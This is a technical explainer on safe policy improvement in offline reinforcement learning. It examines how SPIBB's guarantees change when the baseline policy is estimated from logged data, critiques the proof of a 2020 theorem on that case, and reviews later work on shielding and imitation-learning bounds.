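# Safe policy improvement when the behavior policy must be estimated from data

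## Safe policy improvement and why it asks for the logging policy

Safe policy improvement is the problem of using a record of past decisions to compute a new decision rule that, with high probability, does no worse than the old one. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences unfold over time. The record might come from a hospital ward, a factory controller or a telephone dialogue system, where experimenting is expensive or dangerous and a bad new rule can do harm for a long time before anyone notices.

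The best-known method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It changes the old policy only where the data provide enough evidence and copies it everywhere else. Copying it requires knowing the probability that the old policy chose each option in a given situation, and often nobody recorded these probabilities.

### Decisions, values and logs

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

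Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) used a toy problem called Wet Chicken as a test case in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. A boat floats on a river of 25 squares that ends in a waterfall. The paddler can drift, hold, paddle back, go left or go right. The reward rises as the boat nears the waterfall, but a boat that goes over starts again at the far end. Currents and turbulence make the outcome of each action uncertain.

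A policy π gives, for every state s, a probability π(a|s) for each action a. Its value from a state is the discounted sum of rewards one expects from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The performance of π in a decision process M, written ρ(π, M), is its value from the initial state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy after that. On the river, random paddling has a performance of 20.7. A hand-made policy that steers for the middle and acts at random a tenth of the time scores 29.8, and the best possible policy scores 43.1.

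An offline dataset is a fixed collection of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as seeking the policy with the highest expected discounted reward using only such a dataset. The policy that produced the data is the baseline, $\pi_b$, also called the behavior policy or logging policy.

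The obvious way to use a dataset is to estimate a model from it, compute the best policy for that model, and deploy it. If the boat tried to hold position in some square 40 times and slid forward in 10 of them, the estimated probability of sliding forward is 0.25. The estimated reward is the average of the logged rewards. These estimates are unreliable for actions with few observations. If an action appears once in the log and happened to end well, it ends well every time in the estimated model, and a procedure that maximizes estimated value favors such actions.

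Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested the plain method on a 25-square grid with four moves, repeating the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data. The method beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log held only one or two examples of them. A similar problem occurs in larger tasks, where a neural network estimates the values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* describes how estimates for actions poorly represented in the data rely on extrapolation, and how the error spreads when each estimate is used to compute the next.

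### The promise, with its two allowances

Safe policy improvement puts a condition on the output. Writing M* for the true environment, the new policy π must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The margin ζ is the largest loss we tolerate, and δ is the largest probability we accept of losing more than ζ. This probability is taken over the random sampling of the logged trajectories.

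Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy the safe policy improvement condition without improving on the baseline, because ζ allows some slack. They also stress that "safe" here means safe relative to the baseline. If the old policy drove the boat over the waterfall twice an hour, a new policy that does the same still satisfies the condition.

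Anyone who has the baseline policy can always return it unchanged, which meets the condition with ζ = 0. The interesting problem is to improve on it where the data permit.

### The SPIBB rule

Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier theorem, which guarantees that the plain method is safe if every state-action pair appears in the log at least some large number of times. Real logs almost never meet that requirement. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) reports that the smallest count is almost always zero, even on very small tasks. SPIBB therefore drops this requirement. The user picks a count threshold N∧, and the algorithm treats each pair seen fewer than N∧ times as uncertain. For uncertain pairs, the new policy must use the baseline's probability exactly. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-sampled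 action with the highest estimated value.

The example in the original paper has a single state and four actions, of which the first and last are rare. The last column is for a looser variant of the rule.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Seen at least N∧ times? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
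| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 1 and 4 keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Actions 2 and 3 share the other 0.7, and the algorithm moves all of it to action 3, the better of the two. Action 4 has the highest estimated value, 4, but that estimate rests on too little data for the algorithm to act on it. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. The plain method would have put all the probability on action 4, for an estimated value of 4.

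The algorithm performs this improvement step in every state, recomputes the action values of the resulting policy in the estimated model, and repeats until nothing changes. The looser variant can lower a rare action's probability but not raise it, so it also reduces the probability of action 1 from 0.1 to 0. It has no guarantee, though Laroche and colleagues found it safer than the strict rule in most of their experiments.

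A hard threshold is abrupt, since the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for a state-action pair seen N∧ − 1 times but can change it for a pair seen once more. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state. Its method, Soft-SPIBB, weights each action's change in probability by the uncertainty about that action and keeps the sum of the weighted changes at or below a fixed ε. The new policy can then slightly change the probability of a rarely seen action, and it has much more room to change that of a common one.

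The main safety theorem for Soft-SPIBB assumes that the expected uncertainty about the next state-action pair is always less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, which doesn't always hold. Scholl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which one state leads with equal probability to any of n end states. The visits to the first state are split among the n successors, so the average uncertainty there is at least √n times as large. For any γ above about 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also proposed a corrected variant with an extra constraint, which does have a safety proof.

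### What the 2019 theorem guarantees

SPIBB itself has a sound guarantee. In the version that Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, the policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ that SPIBB returns satisfies the safety condition with probability at least 1 − δ for

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \Big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_b, \hat M)\Big)$$

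Here $\hat M$ is the estimated model, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a return can have.

The first term bounds the loss from estimation error. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N∧, so halving the possible loss takes four times as many observations per pair. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is a rough planning horizon, 20 steps at γ = 0.95, and it appears because errors accumulate along a trajectory. The term also scales with $V_{\max}$, which can be as large as the maximum reward times the horizon, so the dependence on the horizon can be quadratic. The 4 comes from counting the error twice, once for the new policy and once for the baseline.

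The logarithm contains |S||A| because the estimates must hold for all state-action pairs at once, and $2^{|S|}$ because each estimate is a whole distribution over next states. The $2^{|S|}$ factor makes the loss grow roughly with the square root of the number of states, while a smaller δ increases the loss only slightly.

The bracketed term at the end is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It reduces ζ, and it cannot be negative because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB may return.

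The theorem requires a very large amount of data even for a weak guarantee. Scholl and colleagues calculated its threshold on the river for a tolerated loss of 8 and δ = 0.05, leaving the predicted improvement aside. They report that a state-action pair needs N∧ = 1,832,114 visits before the policy may change there. Their stated inputs give about 2.07 million, and the printed figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. The baseline in that experiment scored 29.5, so the guaranteed score would be only 21.5, barely above that of a random policy.

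Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound in *More for Less*. As restated by Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, the bound no longer has the exponential factor $2^{|S|}$, and only squares of |S| and |A| remain. For the river, it is still about 870,000 visits.

Practitioners therefore do not use the theorem to choose the threshold, N∧. Engelen and colleagues note that people usually pick N∧ by hand and then compute the possible loss. Scholl and colleagues got their best results on the river problem with N∧ = 7. At that value, the first term of the 2019 formula exceeds 4,000, although no return on the problem can be higher than 80. The evidence for SPIBB's safety at such settings is experimental, but decent. On the 25-square grid, even the average of the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except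 for the strict rule with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The theorem does not explain that result, and an unknown baseline adds another error term to a bound that was already far too loose to use.

### Two places where the baseline enters

The first is clear from the table. SPIBB copies the probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 from the baseline into the new policy. Suppose it had a poor estimate of the baseline instead, one that gave the four actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.05. The same rule would return 0.3, 0, 0.65 and 0.05. If the estimated action values are right, the estimated baseline is worth 2.1 in this state and the new policy 2.45. The new policy would improve on the estimated baseline but be worse than the true one, which is worth 2.6.

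Soft-SPIBB has the same exposure, since it measures its budget from the baseline's probabilities.

The second place is in the proof. A rare action has too few observations to support any useful statement about where it leads, so Laroche and colleagues avoid making one by regrouping the decision process into options, a standard term for courses of action that can last several steps. Each option begins with a well-sampled action. In the state that follows, the option ends with a probability equal to the baseline's total probability on well-sampled actions there, and the new policy then chooses freely among those actions. Otherwise a rare action occurs, with its probability under the baseline, and the option continues into the next state. An option that arrived in the four-action state above would end with probability 0.7, continue through action 1 with probability 0.1, and continue through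 action 4 with probability 0.2.

After this regrouping, every option begins with a state-action pair that appears in the log at least N∧ times, so the log also contains at least that many samples of the whole option, including any detours through rare actions. A standard inequality then bounds the error in the option's average outcome without requiring a separate estimate for each rare action.

But the logged detours are valid samples of the detours inside the option only if both occur with the same probabilities. A footnote in the proof therefore requires the trajectories to come from $\pi_b$ itself, "so that the options are consistent with the dataset." If an estimate replaces $\pi_b$, the probabilities no longer match. With the poor estimate above, the options take action 1 three times as often as the logged trajectories do.

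Laroche and colleagues ran one test of how much the footnote matters in practice, on the same grid. They collected the data with a uniformly random policy but had SPIBB copy the original baseline, so the copied policy was no longer the one that had produced the log. SPIBB still clearly beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the log held 20 trajectories or fewer.

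That is encouraging, but this violation is about as mild as one could choose, because random data cover every action well. This coverage removes much of the original difficulty, and with 100 trajectories the plain method also became safe. SPIBB still had the correct baseline probabilities to copy, which someone who has to estimate the baseline does not have.

### Who has the baseline and who does not

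Whether the baseline is available depends on who or what made the decisions. Laroche and colleagues had in mind policies trained in a simulator and then run in the real environment, or systems that experts designed and engineers later tune. In those cases the baseline is a program, so one can query it for its probabilities. Nadjahi and colleagues thought the baseline was usually available in this way, and gave dialogue, robotics and pharmaceutical treatment as examples.

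A year later Simão and colleagues, including two of the same authors, named dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as fields where people supervise the data collection but the baseline is unknown. They added medicine, where the record commonly includes what the clinician observed and did, but not the policy behind it. The overlap between the two lists is not really a contradiction, because dialogue data can come from a scripted system, whose policy can be printed out, or from a call-center operator, whose policy cannot.

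A baseline's performance and its action probabilities in each state may both be unknown. Its performance is a single number, which anyone with the log can estimate by averaging the discounted returns of the logged trajectories, without knowing any action probabilities. The action probabilities form a full table, which on the river has 100 free entries, four for each of 25 squares. The performance does not determine the table, since very different policies can perform equally well.

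Some earlier safety methods assume only that the baseline's performance is known. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that knowing the policy itself is both a more informative assumption and a more common one, and Laroche and colleagues call it more natural when the aim is to improve an existing policy. SPIBB could not work from the performance figure alone, because it copies the baseline's action probabilities. Tests that judge a new policy by importance weights also need these probabilities, since they divide by them. Without them, even the trivial safe solution of returning the old policy unchanged is impossible unless the old decision-makers carry on.

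That leaves estimating the table from the log. Behavior cloning does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the logged action from the logged state. The fitted policy is a clone of the baseline. With few states, counting is enough. If an action appears 3 times in 40 logged visits to a state, the clone gives it a probability of 0.075.

However, SPIBB copies the clone's probabilities for the state-action pairs with the fewest observations, where the relative error tends to be largest. If an action was taken 3 times in 40 visits to a state, the standard error of its estimated probability is about 0.04, more than half the estimate. That error is small in absolute terms, so the clone is still fairly accurate in a state with 40 visits. In a state with three visits, every action is likely to fall under the threshold, and the new policy there is then the clone's guess.

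Simão and colleagues proved a version of the safe policy improvement guarantee, with an added error term, for a baseline policy estimated from action counts in the data. Estimating the baseline has since become almost routine. Galesloot and colleagues present their algorithm for a known baseline but note that the baseline can be estimated instead. They estimate it in their own experiments, even though they constructed the true baselines themselves.

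## The 2020 theorem for an estimated baseline

Simão and colleagues asked whether SPIBB needs access to the baseline. They estimated the baseline from the same log that SPIBB already uses to estimate transitions and rewards, ran the algorithm with this estimate, and derived a bound on how much worse the resulting policy can perform than the true baseline. Later authors still cite this theorem when they have to estimate a baseline. However, its proof has gaps, and the bound is far too loose to be useful in practice.

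### A clone made by counting

Their clone is about as simple as a clone can be. In a state that appears in the log, it uses the observed action frequencies. In a state that never appears, it chooses uniformly at random. Writing n(s, a) for the number of times action a appears in state s, and n(s) for the number of visits to s,

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases} n(s,a)/n(s) & \text{if } n(s) > 0 \\ 1/|A| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

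This is the maximum likelihood estimate of the baseline, because no other policy gives the logged actions a higher probability. The proof uses this fact later.

Suppose the log contains 15 visits to the four-action state from the earlier table, with the four actions taken 1, 6, 6 and 2 times. With N∧ = 5, the first and last actions are rare. The second and third are frequent, and the third has the higher estimated value of the two.

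| Action | Times in log | True baseline | Clone | SPIBB with true baseline | SPIBB with clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.133 |

The clone gives each rare action a third less probability than the baseline did, and the new policy keeps both errors. If the action values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are right, the errors happen to cancel, because action 1 is worse than action 3 and action 4 is better. Both versions of SPIBB then return a policy worth 3.0. With the counts of the two rare actions swapped, the policy built on the clone would be worth only 2.8. That would still beat the baseline's 2.6, because the gain from dropping action 2 outweighs the clone's error.

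The rule for unseen states matters when the new policy reaches states the old one never visited. Random actions can perform badly there, as they do on the river. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes a related problem from a simulated steel plant. A hand-designed heuristic may define actions only for the states it reaches, so even a small deviation can lead to a state where the old behavior is unknown. A count-based clone chooses random actions in such a state.

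### How luck alone can make the clone worse

An example with one state shows how the clone affects safety. Each trajectory is a single choice between a good action with reward 1 and a bad action with reward 0. The baseline picks each action with probability 0.5, so its expected return is 0.5. The log contains four trajectories and N∧ is 5, so both actions count as rare.

Whatever the log contains, SPIBB here returns the policy it is given. It therefore loses nothing when given the true baseline, but when given the clone it returns a policy whose value is the fraction of logged decisions that were good. Of the 16 equally likely logs, one contains no good decisions and four contain one, so the clone is worse than the baseline in 5 cases out of 16. It is better in another 5, and its average value is 0.5, the same as the baseline's, so comparing only averages would show no difference between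 the two.

The error shrinks slowly with more data. With 100 trajectories, the clone is worth less than 0.4 about 1.8% of the time. SPIBB would return such a clone only if N∧ were high enough for at least one of the two actions to count as rare, since fixing the probability of one also fixes the other. With N∧ = 5, the log would almost certainly contain enough examples of both actions for SPIBB to put all the probability on the good one, so the clone's error in this state would no longer matter. The error is dangerous in states with few visits, where SPIBB has to copy the clone.

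### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an algorithm that receives the true baseline returns a policy that loses at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Simão and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 concerns the same algorithm when it receives the count-based clone. According to the theorem, the resulting policy loses at most $\hat\zeta$ against the *true* baseline, with probability at least $1-\hat\delta$, where

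$$\hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta', \qquad \hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of trajectories in the log and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The user chooses δ', which sets how much confidence is lost because the baseline is unknown. With δ and δ' both at 0.05, the guarantee may fail up to 15% of the time.

The proof starts by splitting the comparison in two. Writing $\hat\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the policy that the algorithm builds on the clone,

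$$\rho(\hat\pi_{\text{new}}, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*) = \big[\rho(\hat\pi_{\text{new}}, M^*) - \rho(\hat\pi_b, M^*)\big] + \big[\rho(\hat\pi_b, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the new policy's improvement over the clone. Simão and colleagues bound it by applying the algorithm's guarantee with the clone as the baseline, which gives ζ and δ. The second bracket is the clone's gain or shortfall relative to the behavior policy, and it does not depend on the new policy. In the one-state example, the first bracket is always zero, so the whole loss comes from the second.

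To bound the shortfall, they rewrite performance in terms of occupancy. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of visits to the pair (s, a) that one expects under policy π. The performance of π is the sum, over all pairs, of occupancy times expected reward. Two policies with similar occupancies must then perform similarly:

$$\big|\rho(\hat\pi_b, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)\big| \le R_{\max}\,\big\|d^{\hat\pi_b} - d^{\pi_b}\big\|_1$$

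The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs. Both occupancies are unknown, but each can be compared with $d_D$, the average discounted number of visits to each pair in the logged trajectories. The distance between the clone's occupancy and the baseline's is at most the sum of their distances from $d_D$.

A lemma handles the distance from the baseline to the log. Pick any set of state-action pairs and compute, for each trajectory, the discounted share of time it spends in that set. This share is a number between 0 and 1. Add up these numbers over the N trajectories. Replacing one trajectory with another changes the total by at most 1, and the trajectories are independent of each other. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent inputs, then limits the chance that the total exceeds its expected value by t or more to $\exp(-2t^2/N)$.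 The sum of absolute differences between two distributions is twice the largest gap on any single set of pairs, so it is enough to control every set at once. There are $2^{|S||A|}$ of them, and adding up their failure probabilities gives

$$\Pr\Big((1-\gamma)\,\big\|d^{\pi_b} - d_D\big\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \big(2^{|S||A|} - 2\big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big)$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ' and solving for ε gives the square root in the theorem. The exact coefficient of |S||A| is 4 log 2, about 2.77, which Simão and colleagues round up to 3. They then use the same bound again for the distance from the clone to the log, so the added margin has a factor of 2 and δ' counts twice.

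### Why neither longer runs nor a higher threshold removes the added term

The lemma requires independent inputs, but successive decisions within a trajectory are not independent, because the boat's position depends on its previous position. If an environment's first transition leads, with equal probability, into one of two halves that never reconnect, a single trajectory provides no data on the other half, even if it lasts a million steps. For this reason, N counts trajectories, and Simão and colleagues warn that a huge number of samples may still leave a high variance if they come from only a few trajectories.

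If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the loss is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the added term is smaller than this only when N exceeds roughly 1.5 times |S||A|. The river has no natural end, so someone could log it as one continuous run. N would then be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing, however long the run lasted.

With a known baseline, the user can always make SPIBB safer by raising N∧. If the threshold is high enough, every pair counts as rare, so SPIBB returns the baseline and the loss is zero. With a clone, the same setting returns the clone, which still falls short of the true baseline. Simão and colleagues explain why no parameter setting could remove this shortfall. If one could, a user could get a guarantee of near-optimal performance from an empty log by pretending that an optimal policy had produced it.

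The clone's added term and SPIBB's own bound both grow with the square root of the number of states. The added term also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's bound depends on that number only through a logarithm. Doubling the number of actions therefore raises the added term by about 40% and hardly changes SPIBB's bound. The added term is linear in the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). But for a fixed number of logged decisions, there are fewer trajectories when each is longer, so Simão and colleagues put the total dependence at the horizon to the power 3/2.

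### Two doubtful steps in the proof

Two steps in this argument do not seem to hold. Simão repeats both almost word for word in the 2023 thesis. No published critique or repair is easy to find, so the objections below are an independent reading of the proof, not an established result.

The first doubtful step is applying the algorithm's guarantee with the clone as baseline. Simão and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the clone was more likely than the true baseline to generate the log, and write, "Hence, we may consider it as a potential behavioural policy." But a safe policy improvement guarantee applies to a policy fixed before the log is generated, and it says that at most a fraction δ of the logs that policy could generate are unlucky. The clone is chosen after the log exists, and each log has a different clone. Every log could therefore be unlucky for its own clone without violating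 the guarantee for any fixed policy.

The clone's high likelihood does not help either, because the clone has it by construction, whether the log is good or bad. Suppose all four decisions in the one-state example were bad. The clone then always takes the bad action, so its value is zero. It is still 16 times as likely as the true baseline to have generated the log, because it would reproduce the log with certainty, while the true baseline would do so 1 time in 16.

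The theorem is false as stated, because it covers *any* algorithm that is safe with the true baseline. One counterexample for the one-state problem is an algorithm that compares the baseline it receives with the action frequencies in the log. If the two match exactly, it returns the policy that always takes the bad action. Otherwise, it returns the baseline unchanged. With an odd number of trajectories, a 50/50 baseline can never match the log exactly, so the algorithm is safe with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. The clone always matches the log, so the algorithm always returns the worst possible policy when given the clone, for an average loss of 0.5. With 100,001 trajectories and δ' = 0.05, the theorem would limit the loss to about 0.02 with probability 0.9.

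This algorithm is unsafe for some other baselines, such as one that always takes the good action and therefore always matches its own log. An easy fix is to have the algorithm give the bad response only when the match is exact and both actions have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For any fixed baseline, an exact match in that range has a probability below 0.5%, but the clone of a 50/50 baseline still triggers the bad response practically every time.

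SPIBB does nothing so strange, and there may well be a correct proof for it specifically. In a footnote, Laroche and colleagues require the log to come from the policy that SPIBB copies. The count-based clone meets that requirement in a limited sense, since in each logged state it takes rare actions exactly as often as they appear in the log. It also gives little weight to the actions about which least is known. If an action was taken once in 15 visits to a state, the estimate of where it leads is nearly worthless, but the clone takes it only one time in 15. A proof still needs an inequality that remains valid for a policy fitted to the same sample.

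Splitting the log would not satisfy the footnote's condition. Fitting the clone on the first half and running SPIBB on the second would make the clone independent of the data that SPIBB uses, but that data would still come from the true baseline, not the clone.

Simão and colleagues also suggest that other estimates, such as those using a Bayesian prior, should work as long as the estimate "remains a policy that could have generated the dataset." That condition is too weak to support the argument, because a uniformly random policy could have generated any dataset.

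The second doubtful step is applying the lemma again, this time to the distance between the clone and the log. The lemma applies to a log and the policy that produced it, but the clone did not produce this log. Simão and colleagues observe that the clone and the log are correlated, since the clone comes from the log. They call this "a positive correlation," meaning that the clone is closer to this log than it would be to an independent log of the same size. On that basis they assume independence and apply the lemma, but they do not derive the claim about closeness.

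The claim is plausible, and in the one-state example the clone's occupancy equals the log's exactly. In longer problems the two may differ, because the clone matches how often the log takes each action in each state, but its occupancy also depends on the environment's true transition probabilities, which may not match the transition frequencies in the log.

Even if the closeness claim is true, it does not justify the next step in the proof. An independent log from the true baseline would cluster around the baseline's occupancy, and the distance between that occupancy and the clone's is what the proof is meant to bound. The lemma would apply to an independent log generated by the clone, so this step, too, works only if we may treat the clone as the source of the data.

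The doubts concern whether this proof establishes the conclusion about the clone's shortfall. That conclusion could still be right, and imitation learning theory has other ways to bound a clone's error.

Simão and colleagues present their theorem as also covering Soft-SPIBB, but there the problem is more basic. Soft-SPIBB's own guarantee depends on an assumption that can fail, so there is no generally valid ζ to which the clone's term could be added. Scholl and colleagues list Simão and colleagues among those who repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

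### How large the bounds are

Leaving the proof aside, consider what the theorem would give on a small problem. Let there be 50 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which also ends the trajectory, so every return lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 trajectories and δ' = 0.05, the added term is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{1 - 0.95}\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 200 + 4\log 20}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 22$$

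No policy can lose more than 1 in this problem, so the term is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes about 490,000 trajectories. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 49 million.

SPIBB's own model-error term is even larger. At N∧ = 7 and δ = 0.05, the formula of Laroche and colleagues gives about 280 for the same problem, so not knowing the baseline makes the bound only 8% worse. Raising N∧ reduces SPIBB's term to 22 at around 1,100 visits per pair and to 0.1 at about 56 million, but the clone's term stays at 22.

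Much of this looseness comes from the method of proof. The average of the 1,000 logged returns is an estimate of the baseline's performance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, puts the error of that estimate at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

with 95% probability. Compare this with the first half of the clone's term, about 11, which bounds the effect on performance of the distance between the baseline and the log. The average return links the log to the baseline's performance about 250 times more tightly. The proof pays for controlling the visits to all 200 state-action pairs at once, when only one weighted sum of them matters. It then multiplies by $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20, as though a trajectory could collect the reward at every step.

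We cannot estimate the clone's performance in the true environment by averaging returns, because nobody has run the clone there. We can compare its performance in the estimated model with the average return in the logged data. A large difference would suggest that the clone, the model or both are poor, but agreement would not prove that the clone performs well in the true environment.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 treat the baseline

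Engelen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the baseline is given. They aim to get more out of a limited log when some transition probabilities are known to be equal. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Their algorithm pools the samples from all state-action pairs that share probabilities, so more pairs reach the threshold N∧. They also remove actions that cannot be optimal, which requires no data. For each state, they compute the best value the user could secure if chance always produced the worst outcome. They then delete any action that leads to a lower value than that even when chance always produces the best outcome. In some environments, each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100.

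The paper's experiments also show how large its bounds are in ordinary test problems. In three of the five environments, some of the 1,024 repeated runs ended below the baseline. The losses were more severe with pooling, because a single wrong estimate then affects many pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses stayed within the allowed margin ζ. But at N∧ = 200 and δ = 0.05, that margin was about 2,895 in a taxi-driving task and 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. If each round of the game is worth one point either way, no policy can fall more than 40 points below the baseline, so any policy would stay within a margin of 41. Raising N∧ to 1,000 reduced the game's margin to 19.

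Engelen and colleagues built their baselines by shifting a fixed share of probability from an optimal policy's best action to the others, so they knew the exact probabilities. Someone who didn't know these probabilities could still benefit from pooling, because SPIBB would copy fewer probabilities from the clone. But pooling would not improve the clone itself, because even if we know that two squares are equally slippery, we still don't know which way the old policy tended to steer in either of them.

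Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do estimate the baseline, and they combine SPIBB with a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to end in an unsafe state. They use Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability from the log. For each action, they then calculate the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the worst probabilities inside those intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit. They apply the same shield to the baseline, splitting its probability on blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves on this filtered baseline and copies its probabilities for every state-action pair that is rare in the log or blocked.

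Galesloot and colleagues specify in an appendix that their estimate is the count-based clone, including the uniform rule for unseen states. They cite Simão and colleagues as having shown that an estimate can replace the baseline. However, they do not add the clone's term to the margin in their own improvement guarantee, which depends on N∧ and the confidence level. For their largest test, a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states and four actions, that term would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 700,000 trajectories.

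The shield's guarantee does not have this weakness because it depends on how often each action led to each next state, not on the clone. A poor clone can lower the new policy's performance, but it cannot make the shield allow an action it would otherwise block.

Filtering creates another gap between the new policy and the old one, because the improvement guarantee is relative to the filtered baseline, which can perform differently from the original. In some of the tests, the filtered baseline's performance fell as the log grew, because narrower intervals led the shield to allow more actions. If a clone replaces the baseline, both cloning and filtering separate the new policy from the policy that produced the log.

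Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four test problems. The shielded algorithms generally did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of *all* unshielded runs. This is good evidence for the shield. But both versions of SPIBB used the clone, and neither was compared with a version that used the true baseline, so the experiments do not measure how much using the clone reduced performance or safety.

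## Bounds on cloning error from imitation learning theory

Imitation learning is the study of how well a learner can copy a policy from recorded decisions. The learner sees states and actions but no rewards, and tries to perform as well as the "expert" who made the decisions. Many of the theorems hold for any expert policy, even a poor one, so they can be applied with the baseline as the expert. They then bound how far a clone's performance can fall below the baseline's. Simão and colleagues' proof needs such a bound, but their derivation of it is doubtful.

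Most of this theory uses trajectories of a fixed length H instead of a discount factor. A discount factor of γ = 0.95 is comparable to a length of about 20 steps. Below, N is the number of logged trajectories, and every return lies between 0 and R.

### From action probabilities to performance

The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is the product of the initial state's probability, the policy's action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities T.

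$$P^{\pi}(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h|s_h)\,T(s_{h+1}|s_h,a_h)$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the first one. The baseline and its clone act in the same environment, so μ and T cancel in the ratio. Only the policies remain:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi_b}\,\|\,P^{\hat\pi_b}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_b(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\hat\pi_b(\cdot|s_h)\big)\Big]$$

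The average runs over the states that the baseline visits, whereas regularized training usually averages over the new policy's states.

Pinsker's inequality turns this sum into a statement about performance. It limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Since returns lie between 0 and R,

$$\big|\rho(\hat\pi_b, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)\big| \le R\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi_b}\,\|\,P^{\hat\pi_b}\big)}$$

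If the divergence averages 0.001 per step over 20 steps, the total is 0.02 and the clone loses at most 0.1R.

### Actions that never appear in the log

This chain fails when the clone uses raw action frequencies. If the baseline takes an action one time in ten in some state, a log with 15 visits to that state has about a 21% chance of missing the action. The clone then gives the action probability zero, so the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. With 50 such states, the chance that the log includes the action in every state is about 1 in 100,000, so the bound is almost certainly infinite even though the actual error is modest.

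The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every action:

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+|A|}$$

In the earlier four-action state with counts of 1, 6, 6 and 2, the smoothed clone chooses the actions with probabilities 0.105, 0.368, 0.368 and 0.158. In a state with no visits, it chooses uniformly, as before.

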